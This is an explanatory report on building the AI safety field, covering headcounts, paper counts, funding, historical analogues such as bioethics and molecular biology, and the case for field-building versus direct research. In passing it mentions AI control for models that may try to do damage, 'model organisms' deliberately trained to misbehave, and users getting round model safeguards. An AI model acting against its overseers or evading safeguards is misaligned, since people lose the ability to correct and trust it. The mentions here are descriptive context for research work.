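# Building the field of AI safety: strategies, evidence and critics

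## What field-building means and how large the AI safety field is

Field-building is deliberate work to increase the number, quality or influence of the people in a field. In AI safety it includes running courses and fellowships, supporting student groups, organising conferences, advising people on their careers, and funding these activities. Some funders call it capacity-building.

The term "AI safety" has a broad meaning and a narrow one. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, defends the broad meaning, which covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Most people who fund or run field-building mean something narrower. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a career-advice organisation, applies the term to any work, technical or not, that reduces catastrophic risk from AI, such as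 testing whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, objects that the narrow meaning makes engineered weapons a safety matter while leaving discrimination against Black people to "ethics", a field with less political influence. The counts below mostly follow the narrow meaning, though not all in the same way, and they vary considerably with the definition.

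Direct work is the research, engineering or policy work that field-building is meant to increase. Researchers at Redwood Research, a laboratory in California, do direct work when they develop "AI control", methods for keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. Capabilities work, such as improving a commercial model's programming skill, makes AI systems more powerful. The staff of MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, do field-building.

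Several kinds of organisation do this work. Funders such as Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund pay for most of it. Training programmes range from BlueDot Impact's online courses to full-time fellowships like MATS. Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, introduce undergraduates to the subject, and Kairos supports such groups at many universities. Event organisers include FAR.AI, which holds workshops on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and the team behind The Curve conference. 80,000 Hours advises people on their careers, so it is a participant as well as a source, and its guide is partly an effort to recruit field-builders.

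### From two institutes to government teams

The field began with a few people outside mainstream computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Both men worried that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape human control. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the move from philosophy to engineering began with a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Roytburg and Miller also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a critical study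 of the community, describes how web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions held the community together, and how money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX enlarged it in 2022, shortly before the exchange went bankrupt. By then Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had their own safety teams. Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023, and the European AI Office followed in 2024. The Oxford institute closed that year, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to advocacy.

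### Counting people

There is no register of AI safety workers, and the usual figures come from Stephen McAleese, who first counted them in 2022. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) listed organisations working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, estimated how many staff at each did such work, and added independent researchers. It counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. The total was about 300 technical FTEs and 100 non-technical ones, the latter covering governance, policy and field-building. One early reader checked the list organisation by organisation and thought 55 was a more accurate non-technical figure than the 93 then listed.

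80,000 Hours also put the field at around 400 people in January 2023. Its *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000, with perhaps 800 more people in complementary roles. The width of that interval suggests that all of these totals are rough.

McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. He then used their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, along with his own judgement, to estimate how many FTEs each had. He found 70 technical organisations with about 600 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with about 500, for a total of about 1,100 FTEs. He also fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff from 2010 to 2025, which gave a growth rate of 21% a year.

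The totals suggest much faster growth, from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40% a year. Over the same period, technical staff grew from 300 to 600, or 26% a year, while non-technical staff grew fivefold. This explains part of the gap, since the 21% figure covers only technical staff, and over fifteen years.

McAleese's 2022 and 2025 estimates also differ in how they count staff in earlier years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from nothing to its current size, which implied that technical staff had grown by 28% a year since 2000. In 2025 he assumed instead that each organisation had always had its present staff. The 2025 model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010, which inflates the early totals and makes growth look slower. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30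 people in the whole field, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high.

The 2025 list also includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier count, and it has much higher staff figures for some that were in both. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at Cambridge, had 4 or 5 FTEs in the first count and 25 in the second. Adding up the 2025 entries for organisations that already existed in 2022 shows how much these differences affect the total.

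| FTEs | 2022, as counted then | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | about 400 | about 600 |
| Non-technical | 100 | about 300 | about 500 |
| Total | 400 | about 700 | about 1,100 |
| Yearly growth to 2025 | 40% | 16% | |

The middle column errs in the other direction, because it uses organisations' 2025 staff numbers for 2022. The true rate for the people on McAleese's list is probably between 16% and 40%.

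The list also leaves out some safety researchers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, pointed out that McAleese had measured the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which excludes academics who work on safety in ordinary departments. The same researcher put the technical staff of his own centre at 18 FTEs, where the list had 10, and noted that many Chinese groups were absent. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The list may also overcount in places. A member of the Leverhulme Centre guessed that only a quarter of its 25 FTEs worked on the risks McAleese had in mind. McAleese accepted much of this criticism, and the undercount is probably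 the larger error. Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low.

Figures from BlueDot point the same way. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 or more people who have taken BlueDot's courses now hold full-time AI safety roles. That would be almost the entire field by McAleese's count of 1,100. Either the field is much larger than that or BlueDot defines AI safety roles broadly, and quite possibly both are true. 80,000 Hours also writes that the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The 2017 figure comes from an older estimate by Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, whereas McAleese's 2025 list implies more than 100 technical staff in 2016, so the percentage compares two different ways of counting.

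No reliable headcount for 2026 had appeared by that spring, but there are figures for people in training. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for safety researchers in Berkeley, expected about 2,000 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 to complete fellowships of other kinds. Fellowships tend to last months and not every fellow stays in the field, so adding the 2,000 to the 600 technical FTEs of 2025 would overstate the field's size. Still, the field was expected to train about three times its counted research staff in one year, so occasional headcounts can't keep up with how fast it is changing.

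### Counting papers

Counting published papers is a way to measure the field without relying on a list of organisations. A dataset released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety or as one of several neighbouring topics, such as fairness or the reliability of ordinary systems. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The number rose from 9 in 2019, or 0.3% of accepted papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3%, with that year's NeurIPS still to come. The share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.2%.

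The compilers then searched the full texts for links to the organised safety field. They matched the first page and the acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders, and had a language model check every match. They found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. The organised field's output therefore grew thirtyfold, while its share of papers fell from over half to about a sixth. Roughly 85% of the increase in papers came from people with no visible tie to the organised field.

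Field-building may have contributed more to this than the affiliations show. The search finds only employers, fellowships and grants, so it doesn't show whether a doctoral student took an online course or changed topic after a workshop. The compilers also think they missed about 10% of affiliations. Another possible explanation is that language models became widely used products, which gave researchers everywhere reason to study how to steer them and how to stop users from getting round their safeguards. Both explanations could be true, and affiliations alone don't show how much each contributed.

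Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, accounts for 657 of the papers, and alignment training methods for 457. Only 9 are on AI control and 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them. Some of the subjects that dedicated safety groups care about most hardly appear at these conferences, partly because these groups often publish preprints, reports and blog posts instead. The compilers did not score how much each paper bears on catastrophic risk because they found language models poor at judging it. The 8.3% therefore measures how far safety topics have entered mainstream machine learning, not the size of the field, which McAleese tried to count. The compilers, whose work BlueDot supported with a small grant, conclude that field-builders should now put more effort into the quality and relevance of research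 by people who are already interested. This conclusion is relevant to how fast the field should grow and how much effort should go to established researchers.

The rise looks solid. Silva applied a similar definition to 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, close to the 2025 figure of 6.1% in the three-conference dataset. The two datasets overlap, and both rely on a language model to classify papers, so the agreement mainly shows that the trend does not depend on one set of instructions to the model.

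Authors are harder to count than papers. Roytburg and Miller filtered the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and then by language model, and found 9,634 people whose relevant papers were all about safety and not ethics. Only 1,233 of them had written two or more such papers. Whether to count people with a single paper is a judgment call, and including them makes the estimate about eight times as large.

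### Money

No one publishes a total for field-building alone. The closest figure is for Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. The team works mostly on AI but also covers other global catastrophes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's combined commitments to technical safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. If most of the capacity-building money went to AI, field-building took roughly two fifths of the 2025 total. The share for 2026 is unclear. A good part of the increase pays for direct research, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. But field-building grants have grown too. Kairos,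 founded in 2024, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work and planned to double its staff within six months.

The best source on funders as a whole is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a platform that also makes grants. The rows of its November 2026 table add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, for direct work and field-building together. Both sums are rough, partly because some money is counted both when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and when the smaller one passes it on. Many entries are also guesses, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had published no list of its AI resilience grants by then. Commitments also precede spending, since a grant announced in one year may pay salaries for three years.

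Funding for AI safety may grow. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that too few people are available to judge where the money should go. Recruiters have a reason to emphasize such a shortage, but one estimate from early 2026 put the number of AI safety grantmakers worldwide at between 30 and 60.

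## What earlier deliberately built fields show

Several older fields grew with money from a few foundations, and AI safety funders have looked to them for guidance. The main study, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), covers bioethics, cryonics, molecular nanotechnology, neoliberalism, the conservative legal movement, geriatrics, environmentalism and animal advocacy. Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for candidates in collections of philanthropic successes and his own reading, and asked colleagues. He favoured cases that resembled AI safety as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and cases with good published histories.

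He studied the fields very unevenly. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly, but he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement and relied mainly on one book, Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. For most of the others he gives impressions without citing sources for each point, and he warns that these are more likely to be mistaken. His main conclusion is that earlier funders tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

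### Bioethics

Muehlhauser thinks bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, grew in the United States largely because doctors neglected those questions. From 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret the profession's ethical principles for himself. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised problems that few doctors wanted to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists were the recognised experts.

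Foundations paid for much of the early growth of bioethics. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, hired researchers, ran workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* and much of the Belmont Report, an influential statement on the ethics of research on people. Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million in total from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He believes the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but says it is hard to know.

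The textbook mattered because it had no competitors. Medical schools had not required ethics courses, so nobody had written books for such courses, and when schools began to teach the subject, they taught it in the bioethicists' terms. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who reports that none of the 94 schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, and that 84% did by 1984.

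The second figure is probably wrong. The encyclopedia article *Bioethics Education* attributes the 84% to a 1985 study that counted schools with some form of "human values" teaching in the first two years, a much broader category than a required ethics course. Surveys of required courses found much lower percentages.

| Year | Finding in US medical schools |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 0 of 94 required a course in medical ethics |
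| 1974 | 6 of 107 required some exposure to it |
| 1985 | 84% had some "human values" teaching |
| 1989 | 43 of 127 had a separate required course |
| 2000 | 46 of 125 had a separate required course; 104 taught ethics within another required course |

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Ethics Education in U.S. Medical Schools Curricula* (2022) reports that about 79% of schools offered a formal ethics course in 2002, which is hard to reconcile with 84% requiring one in 1984. Required ethics teaching did spread, but it took closer to thirty years than twelve, and schools put most of it into courses on other subjects. According to *Bioethics Education*, a shortage of trained teachers slowed the spread. The courses also concentrated on dramatic cases at the beginning and end of life and covered little of doctors' everyday work.

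Official rules could change practice faster than teaching. According to Baker, 4.3% of larger hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting up these committees, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had one.

Baker supports his explanation by comparing the United States with Europe. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists had less influence there. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for instance, negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role. This suggests that new technology alone did not create the opening for bioethicists. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of American doctors' neglect from that of the foundations' money, because the big early institutes were also American.

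### Law and economics and the conservative legal movement

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal questions, such as whether a precaution costs more than the loss it is expected to prevent. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Teles gives much of the credit for its spread to one organiser, Henry Manne. Manne taught economics to law professors, founded the first law-school centre for the subject and, from 1976, ran a course for federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the course, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas. Manne also raised money for the Olin fellowships, which supported economics students through law degrees. Sixteen of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

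The judges' course is unusual because economists have estimated its effect. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, confirm the 40% figure and describe the course. It lasted two weeks at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid and families welcome. The lecturers included economists with different political views, such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, though one regular instructor recalled that Manne gave the liberals safe topics. The organisers admitted judges in order of application and for years had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

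Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges on the same court who attended in other years. After attending, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental regulators. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

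The result on the agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In several versions of the analysis, the judges' votes were already shifting before they took the course, and the effect disappears when every case is weighted equally. The method also cannot measure long-term effects or how judges who never applied would have responded. Still, this is better evidence than an attendance count. It shows that a short, demanding course can probably change what people in powerful jobs do, which is different from producing new researchers.

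Manne had two advantages that organisers in other fields may lack. The first was that businesses wanted his subject to succeed. He asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each, stressing what the course would mean for antitrust law, and got the money from all of them within weeks. The second was that good research was easy to do. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled articles that went from idea to acceptance by a major journal in four days. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began to pay for programmes at elite law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to follow. The recorded cost was small. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989.

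The rest of the conservative legal movement did badly at first. Its donors funded regional law firms, which tied the firms to local businessmen who gave up their free-market principles whenever a government favour suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost all of this work. He told donors to depend less on business, organise by issue, compete for students at the universities, and stop paying for activities that were easy to count but achieved little, such as filing supporting briefs in other people's cases. Many foundations took his advice, and by the 1990s they had moved their money to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers, and to new law firms that won important cases at the Supreme Court.

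Teles warns against copying these organisations, because their founders designed them to address the weaknesses of one movement at one time. He thinks the donors' habits transfer better. The donors listened to harsh criticism, backed many projects, learned from the results and trusted their own judgement of people over numerical targets. The last habit served them well, but it is also convenient for any funder, because personal judgement is hard to prove wrong.

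### Neoliberalism and its backers

Neoliberalism is a school of thought that favours free trade, privatisation and limited government. In 1938, 26 thinkers met to discuss reviving economic liberalism, and in 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society to continue the work. Hayek persuaded donors to spend decades cultivating academics, journalists and think tanks instead of seeking quick political victories. In the 1970s, high inflation coincided with high unemployment, and many people concluded that the prevailing Keynesian economics had failed. The neoliberals had an alternative ready, and by 1980 neoliberalism was the dominant economic outlook in the United States and Britain.

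Muehlhauser doubts that this plan would work for every patient movement. Neoliberal policies benefit big companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them and did so aggressively, and he thinks this may be the biggest reason for the movement's success. A movement whose ideas don't enrich its donors might follow Hayek's strategy exactly and achieve much less.

Environmentalism shows that a movement can grow without such backers. Its campaigns often obstruct business, and many of its benefits go to animals or people far away. Foundations gave many of its organisations their first money, but public support contributed more to the movement's growth. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named pollution as a problem needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985.

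AI safety resembles neither movement very closely. Like the neoliberals, it relies on a few large donors, but its proposals only partly serve business. An AI company gains from research that makes its models follow instructions and loses when a safety rule delays a product. Hayek's strategy may therefore work well for promoting that kind of research and badly for promoting safety rules.

### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

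Muehlhauser describes two fields that stayed small, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics companies preserve people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They had preserved only about 250 people in the half-century after the practice began in the 1960s. In the 1980s, Eric Drexler developed the proposal for molecular nanotechnology, which was to build tiny machines that assemble objects atom by atom. When the US government began a large nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, it largely left Drexler out and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

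The advocates of both ideas wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and they were dismissive of scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists resented the publicity, which some wrongly suspected had brought in a lot of money, and they kept the newcomers out. According to Mike Darwin, who is a cryonicist himself and may be biased, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their society's rules to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. As a result, both fields lost their most natural source of recruits and research money.

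Muehlhauser himself raises a simpler explanation, which is that the ideas may not work. Scientists would then have had good reason to stay away, however advocates approached them. Advocates may also have turned to the public because scientists had already rejected them, rather than the other way round. Because both failed fields had doubtful science and bad relations with neighbouring fields, these two cases can't show which mattered more.

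Early popular writing does not always harm a field. *Reader's Digest* carried a shortened version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* to a mass audience in 1945, two years before he founded the Mont Pelerin Society. More than half of about 40 leaders in animal welfare said Peter Singer's book *Animal Liberation* had helped draw them in. The warning about early popular writing applies mainly to fields that need the labour and approval of established scientists, as technical AI safety does.

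### Molecular biology

In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation set out to change the direction of a natural science, which no funder does in Muehlhauser's cases. *The management of science* (Kohler, 1976) is a historian's account of the programme. In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards had mostly paid for university buildings and endowments and left the choice of research to the universities. Warren Weaver, a physicist who took over the foundation's natural sciences division in 1932, wanted to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to biology, a programme he later named "molecular biology".

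Weaver mainly gave grants for specific projects, each worth about $6,700 a year and usually lasting three years. The grants often paid for physical scientists and biologists to work together on a new technique, such as tracing chemicals through the body with isotopes. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects. Kohler writes that he needed capable staff and personal contacts in eight disciplines to do this.

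Simon Flexner, who directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, objected strongly to the plan, arguing that it would tempt scientists into subjects for the money. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to direct research in biology. Raymond Fosdick, a trustee who supported Weaver, conceded that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would become enthusiastic about it. In 1936, Weaver himself admitted that much of the money had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature or quality, and said that the deeper successes were still more potential than actual.

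Weaver also avoided starting a discipline from nothing. He saw biophysics as an "orphan" subject that able young physicists hesitated to enter because it offered few permanent jobs. Building it up would have required the foundation to pay for professorships, laboratories and training, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. Weaver instead funded biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had jobs and students. Within biochemistry he passed over the established American leaders and mostly supported people from other disciplines. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from his programme, knew how to use the new instruments.

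Kohler attributes the choice of field largely to chance. Weaver's predecessor, a plant physiologist, had favoured the science behind agriculture and forestry, but resigned in 1931. Weaver first proposed a much broader programme, which the foundation's president and the Depression narrowed to its biological core. Other accounts give less weight to chance. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the new science "almost singlehandedly". The historian Pnina Abir-Am argues instead that the foundation sped up the use of physics and chemistry in biology but did not give molecular biology its identity as a discipline.

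### What carries over to AI safety

These histories can't show how often field-building works. Muehlhauser found many of his candidates in lists of successes, and a field that failed early would have left few histories for him to read. To say that workshops and fellowships "often work", we would also need to know how many fields had them and still failed. *Philanthropy's Success Stories* (Karnofsky, 2012) discusses a collection of foundation successes that Muehlhauser later searched. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, found few cases, if any, in which a foundation's strategy seemed crucial, and suspected that the choice of area mattered most.

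Spending doesn't predict results very well either. By 2012 the John A. Hartford Foundation had put $451 million into geriatrics, the medical care of old people. That is several times what early funders spent on bioethics, even after adjusting for inflation. The money helped geriatrics grow, but Muehlhauser doesn't report a change comparable to the one bioethics brought about. Bioethicists had the help of scandals, court cases and a subject no other field had claimed.

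The best-supported lesson is to prepare before events create a demand. The bioethicists had institutes and a body of work before the commissions called on them, and the neoliberals had a programme before the crises of the 1970s. AI safety fits this pattern, since people had worked on it for more than twenty years before governments set up AI safety institutes. The timing doesn't prove that the early work led to those institutes, and these histories would probably leave out a movement that prepared for an event that never came.

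AI safety has a mixed record in its relations with neighbouring sciences. It began outside the established science, much as cryonics and nanotechnology did. But machine learning researchers took up the subject after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and most of the recent growth in safety papers came from outside the organised field. Chemists never took up Drexler's nanotechnology programme in that way. Relations with AI ethics researchers remain worse, as Silva's complaint about the narrow meaning of "safety" shows.

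Weaver's experience supports working through disciplines that already have jobs and students. AI safety has done this only in part, as much of its work goes on in separate organisations. These can pursue questions that university departments ignore, but their recruits may face the problem that kept young physicists out of biophysics. Fosdick's remark about sudden enthusiasm also applies to AI safety, where funding is growing fast. Some researchers will relabel their existing work as AI safety, and only knowledgeable grantmakers will notice. Weaver's method depended on such grantmakers, and AI safety has too few of them.

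The Horowitz report is only one case, but a funder can apply its lesson cheaply by paying a critic to examine its whole strategy and publishing the result. AI safety has some similar work, including Muehlhauser's study and the count of conference papers that BlueDot supported, but neither is a harsh critique of the funder's own portfolio like the one Horowitz gave conservative donors.

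## Deciding between field-building and direct research

Someone who could do useful safety research, and could also train or recruit others to do it, has to choose between the two. The usual case for recruiting is the multiplier argument. In 2026 Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, compared spending a little time on direct work with spending the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. The second is probably better, because it adds almost a whole career to the person's own.

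Bergal adds that the argument depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and on how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. She concludes from Coefficient Giving's career survey and the stories of people in the field that fairly simple programmes often change careers. She has only intuitions about the value of the direct work given up, and admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two.

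She still thinks that many of the marginal hires at the larger research and policy organisations would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation or joining one early. A marginal hire is the person an employer would do without if it had money for one fewer. The employers she has in mind include METR and Epoch AI, which study what AI systems can do, the think tank RAND, and Anthropic's safety teams.

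Bergal's team funds this kind of work, and she wrote partly because she thinks too few people want to do it. 80,000 Hours endorses her claim and says that leaders throughout the field broadly agree, but this is not independent support, because Bergal commented on drafts of its guide and her team funds the organisation. She did act on the argument herself. In 2021 she split her time between technical and capacity-building grants, and she later moved entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team was several times more useful. She now thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking look much better than they did then.

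### Putting numbers on the argument

A rough formula shows what the argument assumes:

researcher-years gained = people reached × counterfactual conversion × relative productivity × years of useful work

Counterfactual conversion is the share of people reached who take up direct work and would not have done so without the programme. Relative productivity compares a recruit's productivity with what the organiser's would have been in research. The years of useful work begin when the recruit finishes training.

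In an invented example, an organiser spends a year on a course for 20 people, and the course brings one in ten of them into the field. Each recruit is 70% as productive as the organiser and works for five years. The gain is 20 × 0.10 × 0.7 × 5 = 7 researcher-years, for one year of the organiser's time. If AI progress leaves each recruit only 1.5 years of useful work, the gain falls to 2.1. The break-even rate in the table is the conversion rate at which the course yields the one researcher-year that the organiser gave up.

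| Years of useful work per recruit | Researcher-years gained at 10% conversion | Break-even conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | about 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | about 14% |

80,000 Hours makes a similar estimate for BlueDot's courses. It assumes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 former students who now have full-time safety jobs about 10% more likely to join the field, which comes to about 100 careers. BlueDot has seven staff and began in 2021, so it has used at most about 35 staff-years if the team was never larger. With the invented example's values for productivity and career length, each staff-year produced ten researcher-years. If the courses made people only 1% more likely to join, BlueDot would just break even.

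Nobody has measured that 10%. The calculation also leaves out the time of facilitators who aren't on staff, and alumni who will later leave the field or enter it. It does show that a programme can do well with a low conversion rate if it reaches enough people, since 100 careers out of 7,000 students is only 1.4%.

Organisers can count the people they reach. Conversion is much harder to estimate, because people who were already keen on AI safety are the most likely to sign up for a course, and nobody can observe what they would have done without it. Estimates of the years of useful work depend on forecasts of AI progress, which moved by a year or more during 2026. These two terms are the least certain, and they matter as much as the others because the formula multiplies them all.

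Relative productivity can also vary widely between researchers. 80,000 Hours points out that the best people in a field are often far more productive than the rest, so an average of 0.7 could describe a group of competent researchers, or one excellent researcher among several who contribute very little. The organiser's own talent matters too, because someone who would have been three times as productive as the organiser in the example would need three times the conversion rate to justify the course.

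The formula leaves out what recruits would otherwise have done. One reader asked Bergal why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should move to AI safety. The loss may be small when a computer science student would have gone into finance, but it could be large when an experienced public health doctor leaves that work. Some recruits may also do harm. Critics argue that earlier field-building helped create the leading AI companies, and if so, the formula would need a negative term for such harm.

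### Vacancies, mentors and the value of example

80,000 Hours reports that AI safety employers often see a big gap between their best candidate and the next one, and sometimes hire nobody. It gives this as a reason to recruit more people. But the same gap is a reason against moving someone out of a research job, since the employer may not find a good replacement. Bergal's claim is most plausible for employers with several applicants of similar ability.

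Field-building organisations also have trouble hiring. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship. This is some evidence that organisers are scarcer than would-be researchers, although fellowships usually attract more applicants than jobs do, and many of the fellowship applicants may have been weak.

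There are good personal reasons for this scarcity. According to 80,000 Hours, field-building has lower median pay than technical work, and people find it easier to move from direct work to field-building than the other way. Someone who is unsure may therefore do better to start with direct work. One of Bergal's readers suggested that funders could insure people against failure. They would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month, for up to five years, to anyone who tried field-building at their urging, failed, and could not find another decent job.

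Direct work can also bring people into the field. A good paper shows outsiders a problem they could work on, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016. An academic may train dozens of students while doing research, though 80,000 Hours warns that one who cares little for mentoring won't develop much talent. A policy expert may draft a bill that introduces many politicians to the subject. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that set off a wide public debate. An organiser's recruits should therefore be compared with everything a researcher would have produced, including the people drawn in by the research. For an unusually good researcher who likes to teach, the difference may be small or may favour research.

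Another objection is that a field whose recruiters only recruit more recruiters produces nothing. This is true, so the formula should count only recruits who end up in direct work. AI safety is not close to this situation. Kairos and Constellation expected far more research fellows than fellows of all other kinds in 2026, and most participants in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, which trains people to run student groups, have so far gone into research. Still, a programme that trains organisers depends on two uncertain conversion rates, its own and that of the organisers it trains. If both rates are half what the funder believes, the programme yields a quarter of the expected research.

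The most serious demand is probably on mentors' time, which the field can least spare. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an analysis of its admissions, gives about 120 fellows and 100 mentors for each cohort. If each of the 20 people in the invented example took half a day a week of a mentor's time for twelve weeks, the total would be 120 working days, or about half a year. If the mentors were twice as productive as the organiser, the course would take up another researcher-year, and with 1.5 years of useful work left, the break-even conversion rate would double to about 10%. Mentors also benefit, since fellows carry out research that the mentors want done.

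When Bergal asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, about her claim, he compared his organisation with MATS. He saw them as two approaches to increasing the amount of technical safety research, with Redwood doing it and MATS training others to do it. He found it very unclear which had worked better, but thought MATS was at least competitive and that anyone who advised against joining it early on was wrong. He was less sure of Bergal's claim about marginal hires. He did not know how many of them could found or lead such an organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it.

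Field-building and direct research have also helped each other. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, got there through MATS after talking to Shlegeris at a student retreat. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees with Bergal that people underrate capacity-building, but he puts more weight on capacity-building by people who also do research. He thinks the two kinds of work complement each other and that researchers should spend more of their time helping newcomers. Kaufman and Greenblatt both have close ties to Bergal's employer, which funds Redwood. Still, Greenblatt's proposal is practical because a researcher can give a tenth of her time to mentoring without leaving her job, and can stop if her fellows learn little.

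### If little time is left

Timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, could change the whole comparison between field-building and direct research. One commenter on Bergal's argument, who expected AI to surpass the top human experts in 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who begin AI safety work in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems. He would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment. Bergal accepts that short timelines weaken the case for work with school pupils. But she says that older recruits she has seen, including some university students, often do useful work less than a year after getting involved.

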